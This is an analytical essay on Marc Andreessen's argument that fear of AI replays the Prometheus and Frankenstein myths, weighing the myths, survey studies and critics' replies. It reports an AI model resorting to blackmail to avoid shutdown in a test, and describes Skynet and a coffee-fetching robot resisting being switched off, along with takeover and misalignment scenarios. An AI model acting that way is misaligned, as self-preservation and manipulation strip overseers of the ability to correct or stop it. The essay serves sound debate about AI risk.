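# Marc Andreessen's claim that fear of AI replays the myths of Prometheus and Frankenstein

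## What did Andreessen argue?

In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that the fear that AI will kill everyone is much older than computers. He says the Greeks expressed it in the myth of Prometheus, Mary Shelley gave it a modern form in *Frankenstein*, and newspapers now illustrate it with stills from the *Terminator* films. He also thinks the fear rests on a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. He argues that a machine made of code is not alive and wants nothing, so it cannot want anyone dead.

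People usually call this danger existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Andreessen calls those who worry about it "doomers", a mostly dismissive label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity.

As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser. He later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which by early 2026 had become the largest American venture firm by assets under management, according to AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). The firm buys stakes in young technology companies, including software makers, cryptocurrency ventures and AI startups. Andreessen therefore has a financial interest in AI, and he is open about it. Near the end of the essay, he writes that he and his firm are "thrilled to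 back" as many AI engineers as they can.

The essay came out on 6 June 2023, after months of public warnings about AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for two decades, replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to require licences for the most capable models. A week before Andreessen published, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

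Politics prompted Andreessen to write. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded later that month, he told the newsletter's author, Ben Thompson, that people could hold whatever opinions they liked, but the "hysterical freakout" had now reached Washington and Brussels. Lawmakers were hearing demands for regulation "under conditions of hysteria", and he felt he could not let that go on.

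### The argument, step by step

Under the heading "Will AI Kill Us All?" Andreessen makes these claims, in this order:

1. People have long feared that a technology of their own making will rise up and destroy them. The fear is "deeply coded into our culture".
2. Stories carry it. Prometheus brought humans fire and, more generally, *technē* (the Greek word for craft, skill and practical know-how), and the gods condemned him to perpetual torture. In *Frankenstein*, as Andreessen summarises it, we develop the technology for eternal life, which then tries to destroy us. *The Terminator* gets a smaller part: he mentions only the red-eyed robot whose picture accompanies newspaper stories about AI.
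3. The presumed evolutionary purpose of this mythology is to make people think seriously about the risks of new technologies. Fire, after all, can burn down a city.
4. But the mythology leaves out the benefits, which for most technologies, and perhaps for all of them, are far greater than the harms. In practice it inflames "destructive emotion rather than reasoned analysis".
5. AI is not a living being that billions of years of evolution have prepared for a fight to survive. It is mathematics and code, running on computers that people build, own, use and control. To think it will develop a mind of its own and decide to kill us is a "profound category error". It will no more come alive than a toaster will.
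6. The people who believe in killer AI offer no testable hypothesis. They do not say what would prove them wrong, or how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Their position is therefore unscientific.

Even if Andreessen has the stories of Prometheus and Frankenstein right, his claims about them only explain why people might believe in killer AI. They give no reason to think the belief is false. His case against killer AI depends on a separate claim, that a machine cannot want anything, and would be just as strong without the myths.

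Concluding that the fear of AI is false because it descends from myth would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Andreessen comes close to this but does not quite do it. He says that premodern people "freaked out" and that we can apply rationality instead, and then he gives his reason for rejecting the fear, which is that it is a category error. He uses the myths to explain why people hold the fear. He needs to explain how they could be so wrong because he thinks the fear makes no sense, yet admits that some of them are "actual innovators of the technology".

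His remark about benefits is a partial exception, since it bears on what to expect from AI. But he is generalising from earlier inventions, and the remark supports his case only if AI resembles them in the relevant way, which his opponents deny.

Andreessen's argument therefore rests on his charge that killer AI is a category error. A category error ascribes to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, as in asking what colour a number is. The charge implies that the idea of killer AI is confused, not just unlikely, and that no amount of progress in AI could make it less so. This fits poorly with the complaint that nobody has proposed a test, since no test is needed to reject a confused idea. And when Thompson asked what would change his mind, Andreessen said he would reconsider if an AI woke up one day and began doing "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", such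 as building its own chip plants or hiring a hitman to kill him. He was half joking, but his answer implies that killer AI could happen and has not yet.

Andreessen claims that AI wants nothing for two reasons, that it did not evolve and that it is not alive. Speaking with Thompson, he relied on the first. He said that natural selection works through conflict, so "all of us are wired for combat", whereas a machine has in it only "what we design into it". If he is right, machines do not inherit aggression, but this does not show that they could not acquire aims in some other way. For that he needs the further premise that only living things can have aims, which he asserts in the essay without argument.

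Thompson also raised the paperclip problem, a thought experiment about an AI that does harm without malice. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. This is an extreme case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Andreessen does not discuss misalignment in this sense in his essay, where he uses "AI alignment" to mean the effort to stop AI from producing hate speech and misinformation. In the interview he called the paperclip story a logical fallacy, because it requires a machine clever enough to escape every control and yet "so stupid that all it wants to do is make paperclips". People who worry about AI call the underlying idea orthogonality, meaning that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. Andreessen called this a sleight of hand.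 Thompson then asked whether Andreessen's own picture, a machine more intelligent than any human but with no will or drive, was not just as orthogonal. Andreessen compared his opponents' theory to the Marxist notion of false consciousness and added that chatbots could already reason quite well about morals, but neither point really answered Thompson's question.

The essay is less sweeping than readers may remember. Andreessen describes the alarm of 2023 as a moral panic, a sociologist's term for public alarm out of proportion to the threat that provokes it. But he grants that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic may start from "a legitimate concern" and inflate it, and he does not write that fear of a new technology is always baseless. He contrasts myth with engineering only in the interview, where he said that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on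 the dangers of advanced AI, might do as science fiction but that he saw nothing in it resembling engineering.

### The passage in its setting

Andreessen opens with a list of the benefits he expects from AI, including a tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist. Before turning to Prometheus, he asks why people fear AI and answers that every important technology, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a panic.

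Andreessen next divides people who are alarmed about AI into Baptists and Bootleggers. He takes this from an economist's model of regulation, in which sincere reformers give cover to people who profit from the rules. The names come from Prohibition, when devout Christians campaigned against alcohol and smugglers grew rich on the ban. In the AI version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens human survival, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out startups and open-source competitors. Andreessen says the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail." The same banks then grew larger. The model concerns who gains from regulation, and he notes that the Baptists may be right about the danger and still end up serving the Bootleggers.

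He then writes that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and promises to consider the arguments "on their merits". He does so for a few paragraphs, on the category error and testability, then returns to motives. He suggests that some inventors who express guilt are really claiming credit, as the mathematician John von Neumann said of Robert Oppenheimer's regrets about the atomic bomb. He says that professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that AI risk has become an apocalyptic cult in the San Francisco Bay Area. He supports the cult charge by quoting Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism with AI terms inserted in brackets. This explanation does not fit very well with the myth explanation, because a fear coded into a whole culture ought to turn up everywhere, and it cannot explain why one small group in California feels it much more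 strongly than their neighbours.

The essay continues through four more risks. Andreessen rejects three:

- *AI will ruin society with harmful content.* He sees in this a campaign for censorship, which he expects to spread from social media to AI.
- *AI will take all the jobs.* He answers that there is no fixed amount of work to be done. Machines lower prices, people spend what they save on other things, and new jobs follow.
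- *AI will cause crippling inequality.* Owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to everyone, he says, so its benefits spread.

Andreessen accepts the risk that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will all use it, "no question". He would counter the danger with existing laws and AI built for defence, and he lists biological weapons among the crimes to prevent. He dismisses the idea of a machine that *decides* to kill as a category error, but a catastrophe that a person causes with a machine's help falls under the risk he calls real. That risk can include existential ones, because the definition of existential risk covers an extinction of either kind.

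Andreessen is most alarmed by the prospect that China will lead the world in AI. He argues that American companies, large and small, should build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, and that governments should place no regulatory barriers on open-source AI.

### From the *Manifesto* to 2026

Andreessen returned to the myth more briefly four months later in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which he published on 16 October. He writes that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares" in updated forms, and he names *Frankenstein*, Oppenheimer and *Terminator*. Oppenheimer is new to the list. The June essay had presented him only as a man who made too much of his guilt, and Christopher Nolan's film about him opened in July. His story differs from the other two because the bomb did what its designers meant it to do and did not turn on them. Including him broadens the myth to cover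 any story in which people come to regret what they have built.

The *Manifesto* contains no argument that AI cannot want things. The line about Prometheus appears under the heading "Lies", among the things that "we are told", and "existential risk" comes first in a list of names for what Andreessen calls a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. He also uses old stories in support of technology. He calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone", after the substance that alchemists hoped would turn base metal into gold, and urges his readers to conquer dragons. He was still using the image of the stone in January 2026, when he told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in *Marc Andreessen: The real AI boom hasn't even started yet* that AI "is the philosopher stone".

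Andreessen has not withdrawn the 2023 argument. In January 2026 his firm re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the essay, and still described fears of existential catastrophe as "misplaced". His newer objections are about speed and institutions. In April he argued that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, given what his firm, introducing *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), called the "messy reality of 8 billion people". In June, in Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he focused on how regulation and infrastructure hold AI back. These objections don't rely on the Prometheus myth, and they could be true even if a machine can have goals.

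In May 2026 Andreessen made a new argument, that stories about dangerous AI can lead a model to behave dangerously. He was responding to a finding by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In a test scenario the year before, its Claude Opus 4 model had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic attributed this mainly to training on internet text, including science fiction, that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). Andreessen blamed the doomers in particular. According to *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), a written summary of an episode of his firm's podcast, he said that they wrote the frightening scenarios and that the model learned from them and acted them out. His first piece of advice was not to build a killer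 AI, and his second was "don't train it on data that says it's supposed to be a killer AI".

In Andreessen's 2023 argument, the stories misled people about harmless machines. In this version, the machine learns from the stories, and they change what it does. Andreessen can still say that Claude wanted nothing and was only imitating what it had read. But he had told Thompson that a machine contains what we design into it, and nobody at Anthropic designed Claude to blackmail anyone. By his own account, Claude learned to do that from what it read, which makes it a case of misalignment.

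## Do the old stories say this, and do they explain the fear?

Andreessen could be right about where the fear of AI comes from even if he is wrong that the old stories are about technology rising up against us. His claim about the stories is easier to check than his explanation of the fear.

### Prometheus

The Greek poet Hesiod told the oldest surviving version of the Prometheus myth around 700 BC, in the *Theogony* and the *Works and Days*. Prometheus, a Titan, cheats Zeus out of the better share of a sacrificed ox. Zeus withholds fire from humans in revenge, and Prometheus steals it for them in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus chains him up and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which keeps growing back. To punish the humans, Zeus has the craftsman god Hephaestus mould a woman, Pandora, out of earth and water. She opens a great jar and releases toil and disease, which humans had not known before.

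Humans do suffer in Hesiod's version, which makes it the best support Andreessen could find among the Greeks. But the fire harms nobody; Zeus causes the suffering, as punishment for the theft. Pandora is closer to Andreessen's theme than the fire is, since she is an artificial being whose arrival ruins human life. Even she doesn't fit, because gods made her and she does what Zeus wanted.

*Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy traditionally credited to Aeschylus, portrays Prometheus much more favorably. Zeus plans to wipe out humankind and replace it with a new race, and only Prometheus opposes him. He gives people fire and teaches them to build houses, count, write, tame animals and sail. Before that, he says, they lived like ants in sunless caves. Zeus's servants nail him to a rock as punishment. The threat of human extinction in this play comes from a god, and the bringer of *technē* prevents it.

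Virginia Postrel's *The Myth of Prometheus Is Not a Cautionary Tale* responds to Andreessen's claim, made on a podcast, that the myth focuses on fire as a weapon. Postrel is a former editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, and her best-known book, *The Future and Its Enemies*, defends open-ended innovation. She quotes a long passage of the play and calls the story "a myth founded in gratitude". She argues that Zeus punishes Prometheus for loving humankind, and that the punishment shows the tyranny of Zeus, not the dangers of fire.

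That is a fair reading of Aeschylus. Postrel is less convincing about the Greeks in general, because Hesiod's Prometheus is a trickster whose cleverness leaves humans worse off. Still, neither poet gives Andreessen's claim much support, because nobody in either version uses the stolen fire as a weapon, and the technology itself never harms the people who have it.

*Why the Myth of Prometheus Haunts Talk of Technology?* (Vinsel, 2024) gives Andreessen better support. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, accepts that many basic books on mythology present Prometheus as a champion of humanity, but he thinks Andreessen is right about how people use the myth now. He writes that when people bring up Prometheus, they are almost always talking about the damage that technology does. For example, the writer Andri Snær Magnason traces the atomic bomb and the climate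 crisis to "good old Prometheus". Vinsel suspects that *Frankenstein* changed the meaning of the myth, and that recent coinages such as "Frankenfoods" helped.

"Almost always" is too strong. The Libertarian Futurist Society, an association of science fiction fans, gives out annual Prometheus Awards. Its founder, Grossberg, explains in *Who was Prometheus?* that the name honours a hero who defied a tyrant. But Vinsel and Postrel can both be right, since Postrel is writing about the ancient myth and Vinsel about its modern use. Postrel takes Andreessen's mistake as a sign of how far hostility to technology has spread, if even a techno-optimist now reverses the story's meaning.

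Vinsel supports Andreessen only in part, though, because Andreessen treats the fear as a premodern relic. If the frightening Prometheus is mostly a product of the last two centuries, the fear arose among people who lived with industrial technology, and some of them may have learned it from experience.

### Frankenstein

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs annotated Andreessen's essay. Beside the line about "the technology for eternal life", he wrote that he was "pretty sure" Andreessen had never read *Frankenstein* and "has no idea what happens in it".

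Mary Shelley's Victor Frankenstein is a student who discovers how to give life to dead matter. The phrase about eternal life has some basis, because as a boy he read the alchemists and dreamed of an elixir of life, and he later hopes his discovery might one day restore the dead. But Victor makes nobody immortal. He builds a new living being and runs away from it on the night it opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak and read by spying on a family in a cottage. It is gentle at first and turns violent only after people repeatedly drive it away. It takes revenge on its maker by killing those he loves, starting with his young brother.

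The creature wants Victor to suffer, but it never tries to destroy humanity. A reader could reasonably conclude that Victor's real crime was abandoning what he had made.

The novel does contain a fear of extinction, but it concerns a second creature that never lives. After the first killing, Victor's creature asks him for a companion and promises that the two of them will live in the wilds of South America and trouble nobody. Victor agrees, but when he has nearly finished her, he begins to consider the risks. She has promised nothing herself, and she may turn out worse than the first. Above all, the two might have children, so that "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth" and human existence would become "precarious and full of terror". He asks himself whether he has the right to inflict this on every later generation for the sake of his own peace. Then he tears her apart while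 the first creature watches through the window.

Victor may be wrong, and the reader never finds out. But he is asking whether to release something that can multiply and that he could not call back, which is fairly close to what people now ask about advanced AI. Citing this scene would have strengthened Andreessen's case that the novel is relevant. It is a weaker example of emotion crowding out analysis, because Victor gives reasons.

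*Frankenstein* also fits poorly with Andreessen's charge of a category error. Shelley's creature is alive, so by his own test it can have the motives she gives it.

### The Terminator

The *Terminator* films match Andreessen's description far better than the older stories. In the first film, from 1984, people build a computer network called Skynet, and the American military hands its defences over to it. Skynet develops a mind, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Andreessen considers it impossible for a machine to make that decision. In the sequel, from 1991, Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off, so wanting to keep running is enough to make it attack, even if it doesn't hate people.

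Stories in which machines set out to exterminate us go back only about a century. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, artificial workers kill almost the whole human race. Another ancestor is Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *Playboy* published in January 1965. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, calls it one of the earliest popular examples of the familiar idea that a complex enough system will wake up by itself with a powerful instinct to survive. Andreessen seems to have read the plot of *The Terminator* back into the older stories of Prometheus and Frankenstein, which don't have it.

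### Do stories make people afraid?

Whatever the Greeks thought, the fear could still come from films. The case for this usually starts from a resemblance between people's worries and fictional plots. According to *Great Expectations?*, an older paper on social robots, people worry that robots will act on their own, replace humans or escape control, all of which match typical science fiction plots. The paper adds that evil robots are more popular in Western fiction than in Japanese fiction, where robots may also fight on the good side.

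We can't tell from a resemblance between stories and fears which came first, because screenwriters look for things that already frighten people. The contrast with Japan has a similar problem, because countries differ in much more than their films, and people who watch different films may still have the same fears.

A better test follows the same people over time. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and second interviews with 1,205 of them that autumn. How much science fiction people watched predicted neither their support for AI at the start nor any change in it. If films make people hostile to AI, support should have fallen among those who watched more. People who followed technology news almost daily moved about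 0.3 points further towards support, on a five-point scale, than people who rarely followed it.

The link between watching science fiction and people's change of attitude varied a little with other factors. It was less favourable among people who talked more about technology with friends and family, and more favourable among those who followed technology news more. But all the combinations of viewing and other factors that Brewer and colleagues tested added less than one percentage point to the share of variation in attitudes they could explain.

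They also asked everyone for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Science fiction came up in 11 percent of the answers, and 35 people named the Terminator or Skynet. Another 56, about 3 percent of the sample, said AI would take over or end the world. Viewers of science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger out of control.

These surveys can only show correlation. To test for cause, researchers have to control who sees what, as Bingaman and colleagues did in an earlier experiment that Brewer's team describes. Participants saw pictures of either menacing AI, including Skynet, or friendly helper robots, along with a message presenting AI as either a Pandora's box or a means of social progress. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw the menacing pictures with the Pandora's box message, and highest among those who saw the friendly robots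 with the hopeful one. So images from films can shift opinion when the accompanying message has the same slant. This is evidence for part of Andreessen's claim, although it concerns support for AI in general and not the belief that AI will kill everyone.

Researchers have also studied the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Supporters of the ban call these weapons "killer robots", and critics suspected that the name got its power from films. The political scientist Charli Carpenter doubted this. When she surveyed the public, support for a ban campaign was the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it in neutral words. She concluded that the campaigners were expressing a fear that people already had. She did find plenty of science fiction in the debate, but in *Friday Nerd Blegging* she attributes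 most of it to the media and independent bloggers, which somewhat supports Andreessen's complaint about newspapers using stills of red-eyed robots.

In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) also questioned blaming Hollywood, since American films and television show many kinds of robot, including helpful ones, yet people usually think of the uprising. She suspected that people were already uneasy about machines that kill on their own and chose stories that matched their unease. In a later survey experiment, which they summarised for Good Authority, she and Kevin Young found that people who watched more science fiction had more reservations about robots. This differs from the result for AI in the American panel, and it is again a correlation.

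All of this research predates ChatGPT. The most useful recent study is *Envisioning AI futures* (2026). Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

The students drew heavily on films to describe a bad future. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, and some just answered "Like the Matrix!" or similar. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven mentioned it anyway. One student felt the influence of *Terminator* without ever having seen it. The students described good futures in less detail, mostly as smart homes and robots that do the dishes, and few films came to mind.

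But imagining a robot uprising did not lead the students to expect one. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic. Six thought it entirely unrealistic, and most of the others thought it had some truth but exaggerated a lot. They generally put the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to the films' gloom. In the later interviews, after students had used ChatGPT and similar tools, they relied less on films and worried more about misinformation and jobs.

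Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with sixty students in one city suggest that fiction mainly shapes how people imagine an AI disaster, and has much less to do with how likely they think one is. The students don't represent the public, and Vicsek and Pinter did not set out to measure cause. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, likewise describes fiction's effect on lay people as complex and dependent on context.

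Vicsek and Pinter add a possibility that Andreessen does not consider, which is that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it sounds like a film. In that case the stories would make the public less worried than it ought to be.

### Does fiction explain the researchers?

Andreessen most needs to explain why people who build AI fear it, and studies of the general public can't show that. The closest evidence comes from *Why They Disagree*, in which Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used several language models to break down the arguments guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme popular with technologists. They have since extended the work to episodes up to March 2026. The guests are not a random sample, but they include many of the best-known optimists and pessimists.

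Even the optimists rarely blame fiction for the fear of AI. Truong and colleagues sorted the optimists' arguments about existential risk into 38 types. One is that a century of robot-takeover fiction has taught people to see a takeover as the natural next step. Only two speakers used it, once each. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon, and eight argued that the danger lies in human misuse. Five argued that a machine has no drive to dominate or survive because it did not evolve, a claim Andreessen's own case depends on.

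The pessimists seldom told the *Terminator* story either. Four speakers described a hostile uprising like the ones in the Skynet or Frankenstein stories. Three times as many argued that a very capable system with the wrong goals would push humanity aside while pursuing them, even if it wasn't hostile.

Truong and colleagues paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the first point on which each pair disagreed. Two thirds of these disagreements were about causes or forecasts. For instance, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Many such disputes rest on whether AI is a designed artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, as Andreessen firmly believes, or something whose abilities emerge in ways they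 cannot foresee.

Andreessen has offered no evidence that fiction influenced the pessimists, and most of their arguments don't follow the plot he attributes to them. Fiction could still have influenced them, since people don't always know where their beliefs come from, and a scientist who got the fear from a film would probably not say so publicly.

### The hopes have a fictional past too

If roots in science fiction count against the fear of AI, they should count against the hope too. The blogger at West Coast Stat Views argues that postwar science fiction, mostly filtered through films, television and comic books, is the main intellectual foundation of techno-optimism. He regards optimists and doomers as two sects of one movement, both convinced that language models are about to acquire godlike powers. His argument is polemical and he has no data for it, but Andreessen's essay gives it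 some support. Andreessen promises interstellar travel and an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", both of which could come from a science fiction novel.

Friendly machines in fiction may mislead people too. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, a researcher named Singler points out that an AI character has to talk to the other characters, or there is no story. Such characters reinforce our habit of mistaking fluent conversation for intelligence, so people may trust a chatbot's answers more than they should.

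Among the general public, fiction probably encourages fear more than hope, since the Budapest students had plenty of films to draw on for their fears and very few for their hopes. It is harder to say which it encourages more among technologists, who grew up with stories of starships and helpful androids as well as Skynet.

A milder version of Andreessen's point doesn't depend on where the fear came from. Willison (2024), a software developer, posted a remark by the investor James Cham, who calls *Frankenstein* a terrific book that drew partly on people's concerns about electricity. But Cham says it "didn't help anyone really come up with better policies for dealing with electricity", and he worries that many critics of AI are doing the same thing. The complaint is a little unfair to Shelley, who published more than sixty years before the first public power stations, but it is reasonable when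 applied to any critic who offers only a picture of disaster. Andreessen can hardly make it himself, because he wrote his essay in response to the critics' policies reaching Washington.

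## How do people worried about AI answer him?

People who worry about AI can accept everything Andreessen says about Prometheus and still disagree with him about the danger, because a belief with a silly origin can still be true. Someone who learned from "Little Red Riding Hood" that wolves can kill people is right. Rejecting that belief because it came from a fairy tale would commit the genetic fallacy.

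Andreessen could make a stronger argument from the same material. If stories would make people equally afraid of AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear would not be evidence for or against the danger, just as a smoke alarm that sounds all day is not evidence of a fire. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

Even if fear of AI replays an old myth, that shouldn't lower the estimate of the risk, because AI could be dangerous whatever causes the fear. Andreessen himself thinks the myth evolved to make people take real risks seriously, and that it overdoes this. A fear that responds to real dangers as well as harmless things is still weak evidence of danger.

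The stronger argument also works only against appeals to what people fear. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Yudkowsky, makes one such appeal. It notes that the three most cited living AI scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction. One of them, Hinton, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10 percent, and has also said that he actually thinks the risk is more than half. If films had frightened these scientists, their testimony would be worth less. But *The Problem* also gives separate reasons for worry, including that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human ability. In Go, for example, AI took a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Whether that is a good reason to expect the same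 elsewhere doesn't depend on which films the people making the argument grew up with.

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), by Yudkowsky, had already warned against reasoning from films. He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often responded by mentioning the *Terminator* or *Matrix* films. He argued that a film is no evidence of what will happen, because a writer made up the events to suit the story. He thought films could mislead even people who know this, because they start from the plot and adjust it, when they had no reason to start there. Andreessen, who held up Yudkowsky's talk of air strikes on data centres as extreme, made the same complaint about red-eyed robots sixteen years later.

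### Can a machine have goals?

Without the myths, Andreessen's case comes down to one sentence: "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you", because it is not alive. Christoph Janz, a partner at the Berlin venture firm Point Nine, which invests in AI startups, shares Andreessen's hopes for AI tutors and better healthcare. But in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, published a week after Andreessen's essay, he suggested that the sentence deserved a prize for compressing "the largest number of questionable assumptions and illogical conclusions" into so few words. He didn't list them, but the most important is the assumption that only living things can have goals. The usual reply to it has three steps.

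Their first answer is that a system trained to reach an outcome can act as if it wanted that outcome. Developers train a modern AI system by letting it attempt a task, scoring the result and adjusting its internal numbers so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A toaster, to which Andreessen compares AI, isn't trained this way. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After three days it could beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best human players in history. AlphaGo Zero probably feels nothing, but it responds to whatever its opponent does with moves that lead to a win, so the easiest way to predict it is to assume that it wants to win.

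The second step is that many different aims share instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any aim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. This is the reply to Andreessen's point about evolution, since the robot has that reason without having inherited a survival instinct.

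The third step is that harm doesn't require malice. Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster with a doctorate in neuroscience, pressed Andreessen on the alignment problem when they debated on Harris's show in June 2023. In his best-known illustration, from a 2016 talk, Harris said that people don't hate ants but will destroy a colony without a second thought to put up a building. Another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, answered Andreessen's assurance that people build, own and control AI by pointing out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want it to melt down.

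In his notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs accuses him of a bait and switch. Early in the essay, Andreessen describes the AI tutor as "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". A few pages later, he says AI is only mathematics and code, and that it is silly to think it wants anything. Jacobs predicted, correctly, that the essay would never explain how a machine could have every human virtue and no human vice. He also guessed that Andreessen would say the chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife was only processing language and wasn't trying to do anything.

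Andreessen could answer that "compassionate" describes how the tutor behaves, whatever it feels. That is a sensible way to use the word, but the same reasoning applies to goals. If a machine that behaves compassionately counts as compassionate, then a machine that behaves as if it has a goal counts as having one. People who fear AI need only that kind of goal for their argument, because they fear what the machine will do.

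The three steps are still open to doubt. The coffee robot resists only if it cares about nothing but coffee, and its makers could train it to stop when told. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even an AI with motives quite alien to ours could follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Arepo (2026), who admits to not being an expert, thinks in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that nobody has defined shared instrumental goals clearly enough to get real predictions from the idea, and that on its most charitable reading it is a poor guide to how AI systems behave.

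Comparisons with animals have their own weakness. Bostrom compares humans facing advanced AI to gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, says this depicts helplessness without showing how it would come about. Someone who predicts a takeover should say what the machine will be able to do and how that would give it power over people who resist. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists other gaps in the argument, though its author thinks some can probably be filled.

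These serious objections make extinction look less certain than MIRI's researchers think it is. But the critics who raise them treat the danger as a prediction that may be wrong, which isn't enough to support Andreessen's charge of a category error. The critics who have examined the argument most closely don't support him on that charge.

### Intelligence without ambition

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes a better argument for Andreessen's side. In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he writes that takeover scenarios rest on "the fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power". He argues there and in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that humans happen to have both because we are products of natural selection, a competitive process. Machines are not, so they could be intelligent without wanting power.

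Andreessen said much the same to Thompson, but Pinker doesn't need to claim that machines can't have goals. He defines intelligence relative to goals, so an intelligent machine has some, and he expects people to choose them sensibly. This brings him close to orthogonality, the idea that Andreessen called a sleight of hand. If intelligence and goals are separate, a very intelligent machine could have a stupid goal. Pinker answers that a machine that made paperclips and ignored everything else would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and put it in charge. That prediction assumes that companies and governments will be careful, and they may not be.

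Pinker has also mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a post about their 2022 exchange, thought he had missed the point about instrumental goals. A machine with no love of power might still seek it, because power is useful for most tasks.

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, tired of hearing people like himself called paranoid, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates are a spectator sport, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He argued that intelligence is not a quantity that we can extrapolate from animals through clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others,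 and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He wrote that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a good argument that it will do so just before AI reaches human level. In 2022, Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. They did, and an OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in fluid mathematics. Alexander added that a model's abilities tend to improve together, often without specific training. The models best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

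Alexander is right about this, and Pinker has underestimated AI more than once. But greater capability doesn't necessarily make a machine more ambitious, so Pinker's mistakes about capabilities don't show that he is wrong about the will to power.

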